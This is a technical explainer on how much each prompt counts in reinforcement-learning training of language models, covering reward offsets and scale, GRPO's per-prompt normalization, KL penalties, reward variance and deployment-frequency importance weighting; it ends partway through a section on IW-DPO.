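# How much each prompt should count when a language model is trained on reward

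## What a prompt's weight is and when it changes the trained policy

Reinforcement learning is one of the last stages in building a language model. Developers take a model that already writes fluent text, run it on a large collection of requests, called *prompts*, score its *responses*, and adjust its parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The model being trained is called the *policy* because it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt.

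Training on reward uses a large collection of prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook, gives about 31,000 for the reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training recipe ChatGPT inherited, and about 10,000 for the final stage of Tülu 3, a model whose recipe is fully published. The same parameters produce the answers to all of these prompts, so a change that improves the answer to a coding question may also improve or worsen the answer to a question about medication. Every training run therefore gives each prompt some weight, even when nobody chose it.

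### Rewards and the objective

The score is called a *reward*: a number $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. In mathematics or programming, a piece of software can often check the answer and return 1 or 0. Most other requests allow no such check, and for those developers train a *reward model*, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. It learns from comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training fits the scores to their picks. The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry model:

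$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The difference between two responses' rewards is the log-odds that a judge prefers the first response to the second. If the difference is 0, each response is preferred half the time. The response with the higher reward is preferred 73% of the time if the difference is 1, and 95% of the time if it is 3.

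This formula depends only on reward differences between responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every reward for one prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences, so comparison data can't determine this constant, called an *offset*. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proves that the offset can differ between prompts without changing the predicted preferences or the best policy. A high average reward on a prompt therefore doesn't show that the prompt matters more.

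The objective adds up the prompts. Let $q(x)$ be the *training share* of prompt $x$, the fraction of training samples that come from it, and let $V_x$ be the average reward of the policy's responses to it:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_x q(x)\, V_x(\theta), \qquad V_x(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy they define. With raw rewards and nothing else added, this is the *unnormalized expected reward*. Nothing in the mathematics forbids an extra factor $w(x)$ for each prompt:

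$$J_w(\theta) = \sum_x q(x)\, w(x)\, V_x(\theta)$$

If all rewards share a meaningful unit, the product $q(x)\,w(x)$ is how much a one-unit improvement on prompt $x$ is worth to the overall objective.

### Three places where a weight enters

Sampling is the most visible of the three. Draw a prompt twice as often and $q(x)$ doubles, which moves the expected update just as $w(x) = 2$ would. (The two aren't quite interchangeable in practice. Extra draws cost computation and give a steadier estimate, while a larger factor amplifies the noise along with the signal.)

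The scale of a prompt's rewards also acts as a weight. Multiplying them all by five makes the prompt's contribution to the update five times as large. This weighting can be unintentional, because the *reward spread*, or how far apart a reward model scores the policy's responses to a prompt, may differ between prompts.

The training algorithm can add a weight of its own through normalization. The best-known case is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which the company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning. GRPO samples a group of $K$ responses to the same prompt and replaces each reward $r_i$ by

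$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

This is *per-prompt standardization*. Subtracting the mean removes the offset. Dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma_x$ reweights prompts, because each prompt has its own $\sigma_x$. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the policy gets one answer in eight right on one problem and four in eight on another. The standard deviations are 0.33 and 0.5, so the division scales the harder problem by a factor of about 3 and the other by 2. If all eight responses earn the same reward, every $r_i$ equals the mean and the prompt contributes nothing.

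Some algorithms subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation of all rewards in the batch, rather than normalizing each prompt's rewards separately. Every prompt then has the same divisor, so the prompts' relative weights don't change.

*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) expresses the update of every algorithm in this family as an average of $w_x \nabla_\theta V_x$ over prompts, where $\nabla_\theta V_x$ is the direction in parameter space that raises prompt $x$'s average reward fastest. The weight $w_x$ is 1 in REINFORCE, the oldest of these algorithms, and in RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group. In GRPO, $w_x = 1/\sigma_x$.

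Most algorithms leave this factor buried in the formula for the advantage $A_i$. CPGD, a method for stabilizing training on right-or-wrong rewards, writes it out. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CPGD*, treat each prompt as a separate task and multiply its mean-subtracted rewards by an explicit $\omega(x)$, for which they try three settings:

- $\omega(x) = 1$, equal weight;
- $\omega(x) = 1/\sigma_x$, which reproduces GRPO's advantages;
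- the number of prompts in the batch divided by the number whose rewards differ at all, up to a cap.

The last of these has the same value for every prompt in a batch, so it is less of a prompt weight than it looks. It compensates for prompts that drop out because all their responses received the same score, so it changes how much each batch counts but not the relative weights of prompts within a batch.

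Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that reads both images and text on 15,616 mathematics problems, then scored it on six benchmarks relative to the starting model. Equal weight gave 1.09, GRPO's weight 1.11 and the batch-wide factor 1.10. These gaps are probably too small to rank the three, since ordinary variation between runs could produce them. Using raw rewards without subtracting the mean made a much larger difference, giving 0.85, which is worse than no training. Subtracting a prompt's mean reward leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, so the lower score must have come from how training went with a few samples per prompt rather than from a different goal.

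A weight can also be fixed in advance. *RESTRAIN* (2025) describes a method that samples several answers to each prompt from a frozen copy of the starting model and uses the share that agree with the most common answer to set a factor for the whole of training. Prompts on which the starting model is unsure get smaller updates. Freezing the factor prevents a feedback loop in which a prompt's weight rises as the model grows more confident. GRPO's factor, by contrast, changes with the policy, and this changes the objective that training maximizes. For right-or-wrong rewards, *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that choosing the weights on the samples amounts to choosing an increasing function of the pass rate to maximize.

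### Four candidate rules

The choice of $w(x)$ can depend on three properties of a prompt. Its deployment share $d(x)$ is its fraction of real use. Its stakes $s(x)$ are how much better off people are with a good response than with a bad one. Its improvability $g(x)$ is how much the policy's result on it would rise for a given amount of further training. Four principles for choosing $w(x)$ give four formulas.

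- Frequency of use: $w(x) = d(x)/q(x)$, so that each prompt counts in proportion to its share of real use.
- Stakes: $w(x) = s(x)$, so that a prompt counts for more where a bad response does more harm or a good one more good.
- Improvability: $w(x) = g(x)$, so that effort goes where further training still buys something.
- Equality: $w(x) = 1/q(x)$, so that no prompt counts for more merely because the training data contain more of it.

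The formulas for stakes and improvability leave the training share in place. Anyone who wants it gone can divide by $q(x)$ there too.

### When the choice makes no difference

All four principles lead to the same policy in an idealized setting where every prompt has its own parameters $\theta_x$ and training runs until the objective can't improve. The objective is then a sum of terms that share no variables, so maximizing it means maximizing each term separately. Multiplying a term by a positive weight does not change which parameters maximize it, so with any positive weights the policy ends up giving only the highest-reward response to each prompt.

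Most training on human preferences adds a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model at the start of the stage. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the charge. As Lambert explains, a larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to its starting point and a smaller one gives the optimizer more freedom to chase reward. To see what weights do now, put a factor $w(x)$ on a prompt's whole term and a separate factor $c(x)$ on its reward alone:

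$$w(x)\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[c(x)\,r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big)$$

Rafailov and colleagues give the best policy for the plain version of this objective in closed form. With the two factors added it becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\,c(x)\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $\propto$ means "proportional to": one constant per prompt rescales the right-hand side so that the probabilities add up to one. The factor $w(x)$ has gone. It multiplied the reward and the penalty alike, so it cancelled, just as it did without a penalty. The factor $c(x)$ is still there, and it does exactly what dividing $\beta$ by $c(x)$ for that one prompt would do.

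If the reference model gives two responses equally often, their rewards differ by 1, and $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy gives the higher-reward response 88% of the time. Doubling the rewards raises this to 98%, and halving them lowers it to 73%. Sampling the prompt twice as often leaves it at 88%.

The solution for each prompt doesn't depend on the other prompts, so changing how much each prompt counts doesn't change it. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) derive the same formula for a set of responses with no prompt. They treat the extension to many prompts as straightforward, which it is for the ideal optimum.

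Whether normalization changes the optimum depends on where the KL penalty is applied. Many implementations subtract the penalty from the reward first, so a later factor scales both and cancels at the optimum. Standard GRPO keeps the penalty as a separate term in the loss. Dividing by $\sigma_x$ then scales only the reward part, so at any given moment prompt $x$ behaves as if its KL coefficient were $\beta\sigma_x$. The penalty is therefore weaker for prompts with a small reward spread. Few people who use GRPO are likely to have this in mind when they set $\beta$.

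Many training runs on mathematics now omit the penalty. Liu and colleagues trained without it, and their overall score fell from 1.11 to 1.05 when they added it back. For runs without the penalty, the argument from private parameters applies in its simplest form, and prompt weights have no effect at the ideal optimum.

### Why weights matter in real training

Real policies break both assumptions. They share their parameters across prompts, and their training stops early.

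Sharing creates trade-offs. Consider an extreme case, a policy so crude that it cannot tell two prompts apart and can only choose one probability $p$ of giving a long answer. On prompt A a long answer earns 1 and a short one 0. On prompt B a short answer earns 2 and a long one 0. If A carries a fraction $a$ of the total weight, the objective is

$$a\,p + 2(1-a)(1-p)$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so the best policy always answers at length when $a$ is above two thirds and never does when $a$ is below it. The weight alone decides which group of users gets everything and which gets nothing. With a KL penalty, the best $p$ changes gradually but still depends on $a$. For example, if the reference model answers at length half the time and $\beta = 0.5$, the best $p$ is 27% at $a = 0.5$ and 69% at $a = 0.8$. A factor on a prompt's whole term no longer cancels here, because both prompts share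 one $p$.

A large language model can of course tell a request for a recipe from a request for a proof. It may have room for nearly the best response to both. But its updates still spill over from one prompt to another on the way there. For a small step of size $\eta$, the change in prompt $x$'s average reward is approximately

$$\Delta V_x \approx \eta \sum_{x'} q(x')\,w(x')\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta V_x,\ \nabla_\theta V_{x'} \big\rangle$$

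The inner product in angle brackets measures how much training on the two prompts moves the parameters in the same direction. Weight on $x'$ also helps $x$ if the inner product is positive and hurts it if negative. If each prompt has its own parameters, every term with $x' \neq x$ is zero.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, measured this kind of cross-prompt influence in a two-layer transformer with about 100,000 parameters, small enough for exact computation, using 64 single-digit multiplication problems as prompts. They computed the initial rate at which training would raise the log-probability of a particular answer to one prompt, and split that rate into the part due to the prompt itself and the part due to the other 63. For a policy with separate parameters per prompt, the other prompts contributed exactly 0. For the shared transformer, they contributed between 6.6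 ± 1.1 and 12.2 ± 0.8 over three random seeds, and the contribution rose as more of the prompts rewarded the same answer. These results match the algebra, which predicts that prompts influence each other only when they share parameters. However, results from such a small model are little guide to how large the influence is in a model with billions of parameters.

When the training budget is limited, weights affect the trained policy even without spillover. Under plain gradient ascent with private parameters and no penalty, a fixed weight sets how fast a prompt trains, so a prompt with weight 2 gets as far as a prompt with weight 1 would in twice the time. Suppose each prompt has a right response with reward 1 and a wrong one with reward 0, a single parameter sets the odds between them, and all prompts start at 10% right. If training stops when a prompt with weight 1 reaches 50%, a prompt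 with weight 2 will be at 90% and one with weight ½ at about 20%. Given unlimited time, all three would approach 100%.

Experiments on language models suggest that the effect depends on how much the policy has to change. Heckel and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter base model on arithmetic puzzles, starting from an accuracy of about 0.025. Weights that favour prompts the policy mostly fails on raised accuracy to about 0.80, while GRPO, RLOO and a third scheme stopped near 0.74. They found no meaningful difference between the schemes on two models that had already learned to reason from worked examples and started at 0.3 and 0.4. The clock picture only partly fits these results. In the run from scratch, all the schemes climbed together to about 0.74 over the first 150 to 200 steps, and then some of them flattened out. Those schemes might have caught up with more steps, or sharing might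 have held them where they were. The accuracy curves alone aren't enough to tell which.

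## What unnormalized expected reward weights prompts by

Unnormalized expected reward gives every prompt the same nominal weight, $w(x) = 1$. This weight multiplies the gradient $\nabla_\theta V_x$, which is much longer for some prompts than for others, so two prompts with equal weights can have very different effects on the policy.

### The gradient as a covariance

Written out as a sum, $V_x(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$, and the parameters change only the probabilities. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so

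$$\nabla_\theta V_x = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\,u(x,y)\big], \qquad u(x,y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The vector $u(x,y)$ points in the direction that makes response $y$ more probable fastest. Statisticians call it the *score function*, a name that has nothing to do with the scores from a reward model. Its average over the policy's own responses is zero, because the probabilities must always add up to 1 and raising some lowers others. When one of two quantities averages zero, the average of their product is their covariance. Hence

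$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_x q(x)\, \operatorname{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big(r(x,y),\, u(x,y)\big)$$

Adding a constant to a quantity doesn't change its covariance with anything else, so the offset drops out.

Multiplying a quantity does change its covariance. Let $\sigma_x$ be the reward spread and write each reward as $r = V_x + \sigma_x z$, where $z$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then

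$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_x q(x)\, \sigma_x\, \operatorname{Cov}(z, u)$$

Raw rewards keep the factor $\sigma_x$ that GRPO divides out. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, limits what remains:

$$\|\nabla_\theta V_x\| \le \sigma_x\, G_x, \qquad G_x = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|u(x,y)\|^2}$$

$G_x$ measures how strongly the parameters respond to the prompt, so a prompt's effective weight is the product of its training share, its reward spread, and $G_x$.

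How strongly the parameters respond to a prompt can vary a lot between tasks. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025), Wu, Samanta and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on four tasks in equal proportions: programming contests, financial questions about tables, mathematics problems, and a puzzle about building a target number from given numbers. The squared length of the gradient was up to 15 times as large for programming as for mathematics. In a second mixture, of three mathematics datasets, it was up to 33 times as large for basic arithmetic as for the others, which makes the gradient itself about 5.7 times as long. GRPO had already divided out the reward spread, except in groups where every response scored the same, so most of this difference must have another source. Neither accuracy nor the length of prompts and responses explained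 it, and tasks with advantages of the same average size still had very different gradients. This suggests that the parameters respond more strongly to some tasks, although the experiment doesn't identify why. With raw rewards, differences in spread would add to these imbalances or partly cancel them.

### Low spread slows learning

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou et al., 2023) proves that a prompt's gradient is at most $6L\gamma\,\sigma_x^{2/3}$, where $L$ is the response length in tokens and $\gamma$ limits how sharply the network's outputs react to its parameters. (Cauchy–Schwarz gives a tighter bound of $\gamma\sqrt{L}\,\sigma_x$, since $G_x$ is at most $\gamma\sqrt{L}$ and $\sigma_x$ never exceeds $\sigma_x^{2/3}$ when rewards lie between −1 and 1.) The bound depends on the spread of the rewards but not on their average, so it is zero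 whether all responses to a prompt fail alike or all succeed alike.

To see how often this happens, they trained two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on seven text-generation datasets. In three of the seven, many prompts had a near-zero spread and a low average reward. Often the model had continued the prompt's text instead of doing the task. On two of these datasets, the correlation between a prompt's initial spread and the change in its average reward was 0.48 and 0.46 under reinforcement learning, but only 0.05 and 0.16 under supervised training, which imitates example answers and doesn't need a spread.

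Raising the learning rate didn't help. On NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about stories, training reward reached 0.101 at the default rate and between 0.012 and 0.053 at rates 10 to 1,000 times higher. With a supervised phase before reinforcement learning, it reached 0.537. The runs used Adam, the standard optimizer, which rescales the update for a whole batch and so can't restore the balance between prompts within the batch.

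Reinforcement learning may have failed partly because the policy never sampled a good response. Razin and colleagues therefore repeated the test on small classification tasks where they could compute the gradient exactly, without sampling. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time on inputs with a small initial spread, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum.

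Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extended this analysis from single gradients to the whole course of training, with a KL penalty in the objective. Their measure is *reward variance*, the square of the spread. They prove that the time the policy needs to gain a fixed amount of reward grows at least as fast as

$$\Big(\text{average reward variance over the training prompts}\Big)^{-1/3}$$

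Cutting the average variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten. The result applies to the true reward as well as the reward model's estimate of it. Accuracy, the share of response pairs that a reward model ranks in the right order, doesn't enter the formula, so training with a perfectly accurate reward model can still be very slow. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps. It shows that when the variance is low, both the gradient and its rate of change are small, so the policy can't quickly reach a steeper region.

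In their main experiments, Razin and colleagues trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human preferences as the "true" reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's choices, varying how many prompts came with pairs of the policy's own responses rather than pairs from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward, which kept every ranking but reduced the distances between responses. They put all the rewards on the same overall scale.

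| Reward used in training | Average reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, own responses for 100% of prompts | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward was perfectly accurate, yet it raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, but with longer training the gains from a learned reward model level off sooner and can reverse. After one epoch, variance correlated at 0.98 with the increase in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the increase in the true reward. Accuracy correlated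 at −0.28 with the increase in the true reward, but the negative sign means little because these figures come from at most seven rewards, including one built to be accurate and slow.

Further runs used public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters and policies of up to 3 billion. The best reward model depended on the policy. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy, and training on it produced the largest rise in its own reward. But it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise to match.

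These experiments compare whole reward models, while prompt weighting concerns differences between prompts under a single reward model. In preliminary tests, multiplying all rewards by the same constant didn't change the trends. Razin and colleagues point out that scaling also amplifies the noise in the gradient estimates. The 2023 correlations of 0.48 and 0.46 are more direct evidence about individual prompts, though they come from much smaller models.

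### What the spread measures

With right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation of reward on a prompt with pass rate $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. With rewards learned from comparisons, the difference in reward between two responses is the log-odds that a judge prefers one to the other, so it measures how consistently judges agree.

Suppose a policy sometimes answers a greeting with an obvious typo, and 95% of judges prefer the version without it. The reward gap is $\ln(0.95/0.05) = \ln 19 = 2.94$. On another prompt, someone asks whether to start medication after a borderline blood pressure reading, and judges split 60 to 40 between two answers. The reward gap there is $\ln 1.5 = 0.41$. If the policy gives each response half the time, and a change in the parameters shifts those probabilities equally on both prompts, the greeting's gradient is about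 seven times as large as the medical question's.

The imbalance shrinks as the policy improves, because the spread covers only responses that the policy still gives. Once fewer than about 4% of greetings contain typos, the medical question counts for more.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out assumptions that lead from utilities to agreement. Every response has a fixed utility. Each judge perceives it with a personal bias and picks the response that seems better. The difference between a judge's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the same one for every prompt. This last assumption sets the unit of reward. If the biases on prompt $x$ have a scale $\tau_x$ instead, the fitted gap is

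$$\frac{U(x,y_1) - U(x,y_2)}{\tau_x}$$

where $U$ is the utility. Suppose the medical question involves ten times the utility difference of the greeting but seventy times the noise. Its reward gap is then a seventh of the greeting's.

Marketing researchers met the same problem decades ago with the multinomial logit model, a common model of choice that reduces to Bradley–Terry when there are two options. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, warned that the unit of utility in this model is inversely related to the variance of the noise. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applies the point to reward models. Some prompts are harder to judge than others, so using one scale for all of them is like using a single rating system for chess, Go and poker. Sun suggests that reward models could learn a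 separate term for the difficulty of judging. But comparisons within a prompt can't determine that term by themselves, because doubling both the prompt's utilities and its noise leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

A gap of 0.41 could also mean either that every judge is close to indifferent or that 60% strongly prefer one answer and 40% strongly prefer the other. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, cites a proof that pairwise choices aren't enough to recover the distribution of preferences when judges differ, and explains that recovering it takes rankings of at least three responses.

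Real reward models follow agreement only loosely. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. Judges disagreed about the better response in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. Most of the disagreement came from differences in taste or unclear requests rather than from mistakes. Yet Bradley–Terry reward models trained on these data predicted similar reward gaps whether or not the judges agreed. Developers often keep only the majority choice, which makes a 3–2 vote look the same as 5–0, but the gaps were still similar when the models trained on every vote. The sevenfold figure therefore describes a perfectly fitted reward model. Actual models probably give disputed questions more weight than a perfectly fitted one would,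 without any better information about how much those questions matter.

### One habit for two kinds of prompt

A policy can stop making typos in greetings without giving up anything on medical questions. The imbalance is harder to get rid of when one habit has to serve both kinds of prompt. Take again a policy with a single probability of answering at length, now written $h$, and let $h_0$ be the same probability in the reference model. For each prompt type, let $\Delta_x$ be the reward for a long answer minus the reward for a short one. Apart from a constant, the objective with a KL penalty is

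$$h\,S - \beta\left[h \ln\frac{h}{h_0} + (1-h)\ln\frac{1-h}{1-h_0}\right], \qquad S = \sum_x q(x)\,\Delta_x$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value:

$$h = \sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{h_0}{1-h_0} + \frac{S}{\beta}\right)$$

If $S$ is positive, training makes long answers more common for everyone. If it is negative, training makes them rarer.

Suppose 90% of training prompts ask for an explanation and 10% are greetings. Judges mildly prefer long explanations, with a gap of +0.5, which corresponds to 62% agreement. They almost all want a short reply to a greeting, and the gap there is −6, or 99.75% agreement. Then

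$$S = 0.9 \times 0.5 - 0.1 \times 6 = -0.15$$

The greetings outweigh the explanations, so explanations get shorter. If the reference model answers at length half the time, the best $h$ is 43% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 18% at $\beta = 0.1$. If both gaps were size 1, with the judges' rankings unchanged, then $S = 0.9 - 0.1 = +0.8$ and the best $h$ would rise above half, to 83% at $\beta = 0.5$ and more than 99.9% at $\beta = 0.1$.

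The outcome also depends on agreement rates that probably nobody has measured. $S$ changes sign when the greeting gap is −4.5, or 98.9% agreement. A gap of −6 corresponds to 99.75% agreement, or about one dissent in 400 judgements of the same pair. Sun and colleagues note that data for reward models usually contain only one comparison of each pair. A gap of −6 would therefore come mostly from the network's generalization across similar prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, warns against reading a raw reward as an absolute utility and notes that a reward model's extrapolation beyond its labelled data is learned rather than observed.

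### The default against the four principles

The $q(x)$ in the objective is a prompt's share of training, not its share of real use. If competition mathematics makes up half the training set but only 2% of real use, it gets 25 times its share. Matching the two shares removes this error, but it doesn't make influence proportional to use. In the example above, greetings would still override the other 90% of prompts even if they made up exactly 10% of deployment.

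If we replace the greetings with messages from people who have just swallowed something poisonous, the stakes are far higher but the objective is exactly the same. A short instruction still beats an essay, and judges still agree almost unanimously, so the gap stays at −6 and $S$ at −0.15. Shorter explanations for everyone might be an acceptable tradeoff in this case, though they clearly weren't for the greetings.

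Agreement among judges carries some information about stakes, because they can often tell when an answer is dangerous. But Zhang and colleagues found that judges often disagree about refusals on safety grounds, where mistakes can do real harm. A reward model that reproduced this disagreement would give those prompts small reward gaps.

The default is better described as weighting prompts by improvability. A small step of size $\eta$ on prompt $x$ alone raises $V_x$ by about $\eta\,\|\nabla_\theta V_x\|^2$, so the prompts with the largest gradients are those whose reward could currently rise fastest. But gradient size can be a poor predictor of the gain from a longer run. Prompts with pass rates of 10% and 90% have the same standard deviation of reward, 0.3. If a single parameter sets the odds of a right answer, they also have the same gradient, even though the first prompt can gain 90 percentage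 points and the second only 10.

Wu and colleagues found a similar mismatch in practice. Programming had the largest gradients throughout training but some of the smallest gains in reward, and arithmetic kept the largest gradients after its gains had mostly stopped. When they sampled tasks with larger gradients more often, average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.7 points in five of six comparisons and rose by 0.9 in the other. Because they used GRPO, this is stronger evidence against gradient size as a measure of improvability than against raw rewards in particular. The NarrativeQA result shows the opposite error. Prompts with almost no spread in reward had almost no influence on training, although a supervised phase showed that the policy could do far better on that dataset.

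Groups can receive unequal weight even if each supplies the same number of prompts. Suppose half the training prompts are in English and half in Swahili, and the policy answers all the Swahili prompts equally badly. The Swahili prompts then have zero reward spread and contribute nothing to the update, so any improvement for Swahili speakers has to come from training on English.

### When raw rewards would be the right choice

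The default nevertheless has a strong defence. Suppose that training shares equal deployment shares and that rewards are utilities on one common scale. In symbols, $r(x,y) = a\,U(x,y) + b(x)$, with the same positive $a$ for every prompt and any offsets $b(x)$. Then

$$J(\theta) = a \sum_x d(x)\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[U(x,y)\big] + \text{constant}$$

Maximizing $J$ is now the same as maximizing expected utility in deployment. Frequency is accounted for by $d(x)$, and stakes by the size of the utility differences. These differences would be far larger for the poisoning messages than for the greetings, and the shared habit would settle where total utility is highest. Improvability needs no separate factor, because gradient ascent already moves the policy in the direction that raises total utility fastest. Dividing by the spread would discard information about stakes.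 Someone could still object to the goal of maximizing summed utility, for example because the worst-served users should count for more.

Developers can match training shares to deployment shares by sampling if they know how people use the model. The undetermined offsets don't matter because they drop out of the gradient. Real training falls short mainly on the common scale. Choices within a prompt reveal only utility differences divided by $\tau_x$, so the factor $a$ is really $1/\tau_x$. It is constant only if judges are equally noisy about greetings, proofs and medical questions, which is hard to believe. The utility behind a judge's choice may also differ from the user's benefit, since a judge who picks the worse medical answer doesn't have to live with the result.

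Right-or-wrong rewards share a unit, one correct answer, so solving a puzzle counts as much as giving a correct drug dose.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to put responses in the right order, so any monotonic transformation of the true reward works. Correct ordering is enough for picking the best of several responses to one prompt, but not for training a shared policy, because the transformation can change how prompts trade off against each other. In the habit example, setting both gaps to size 1 preserved every ranking but reversed the result.

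They also propose comparisons between responses to different prompts, which could help put rewards on one scale. The meaning of that scale would depend on what developers ask the judges. If they ask which response is better of its kind, a perfect reply to a greeting should beat a mediocre answer about blood pressure. For the comparisons to reflect stakes, developers would have to ask which response does more good.

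## Weighting by how often a prompt occurs in deployment

Frequency weighting counts each prompt in the objective by its share of deployment requests instead of its share of the training set. If 20% of deployment requests are to edit the user's own text, editing makes up 20% of the objective, however many editing prompts the training set contains.

### Why real use is a natural yardstick

With $w(x) = d(x)/q(x)$, the training share cancels:

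$$J_w(\theta) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{d(x)}{q(x)}\,V_x(\theta) = \sum_x d(x)\,V_x(\theta)$$

Weighting each prompt by how often it occurs in deployment gives the average reward on a real request drawn at random. In a test on live traffic, a company estimates the same kind of average by sending a random portion of users' requests to a new version of the model and the rest to the old one, then comparing the average ratings.

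A policy that does better on the training mix can do worse in deployment. Suppose editing requests make up 1% of training prompts and 20% of deployment prompts. Policy A handles 50% of editing requests well and 80% of everything else, while policy B handles 80% of editing requests well and 78% of everything else. Policy A has the higher overall success rate on the training mix (79.7% to 78.0%), but policy B has the higher rate in deployment (78.4% to 74.0%).

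Frequency weighting also suits users who can't predict what they will ask next month, because they do best, on average, with the model that has the highest average quality over their likely requests. Developers can estimate from their logs how often each kind of request occurs, without having to decide whether a wedding speech matters more than a spreadsheet. But frequency weighting doesn't put rewards for different prompts on a common scale, and the average means little without one.

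### Importance weighting and its cost

Statisticians call the ratio $d(x)/q(x)$ an *importance weight*. *Importance Weighting Can Help Large Language Models Self-Improve* (2024) describes the usual procedure as estimating the weights and then training on the weighted loss. The method works only if the training set contains every type of prompt that occurs in deployment, because there are no examples to weight where $q(x) = 0$.

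Large weights also make the training signal noisier. Suppose each of $n$ prompts supplies an independent estimate of the update with the same variance $v$. The weighted average of these estimates has variance $v \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$, while a plain average of $m$ prompts has variance $v/m$. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*, the number of unweighted prompts that would give an equally steady estimate:

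$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Take 1,000 training prompts with the shares above. The 10 editing prompts each get a weight of 0.20/0.01 = 20, and the other 990 get 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. Then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(10 \times 20 + 990 \times 0.81)^2}{10 \times 20^2 + 990 \times 0.81^2} \approx \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{4{,}646} \approx 215$$

The weighted set is equivalent to about 215 prompts drawn from real use. The 10 editing prompts contribute 4,000 of the 4,646 in the denominator, so most of the noise comes from them. The policy may also learn the quirks of those 10 prompts instead of how to edit.

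Having too many prompts of one type reduces the effective sample much less than having too few. If competition mathematics makes up half of training and 2% of use, each mathematics prompt gets a weight of 0.04 and every other prompt gets 1.96. The effective sample is then about 520 out of 1,000, even though mathematics is overrepresented by a factor of 25 and editing was underrepresented by a factor of only 20.

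Drawing the 10 editing prompts 20 times as often gives a steadier estimate than giving them a weight of 20, but there are still only 10 prompts. Capping the weights at 5 raises the effective sample size to about 806, but editing then makes up only 6% of the objective instead of 20%. The best remedy is to collect about 240 more editing prompts, which would bring editing to 20% of the set and every weight to about 1.

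### Estimating the weights without counting types

Two users rarely send exactly the same message, so developers cannot estimate $d(x)$ by counting individual prompts. They can sort prompts into types and count those, but the weights then depend on how they draw the boundaries between types. *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift* (Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does not use types. The method, IW-DPO, adds importance weights to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of responses labelled with the better one, without a separate reward model. DPO uses $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ as the reward of response $y$, and its loss is low when the preferred response has the higher reward.

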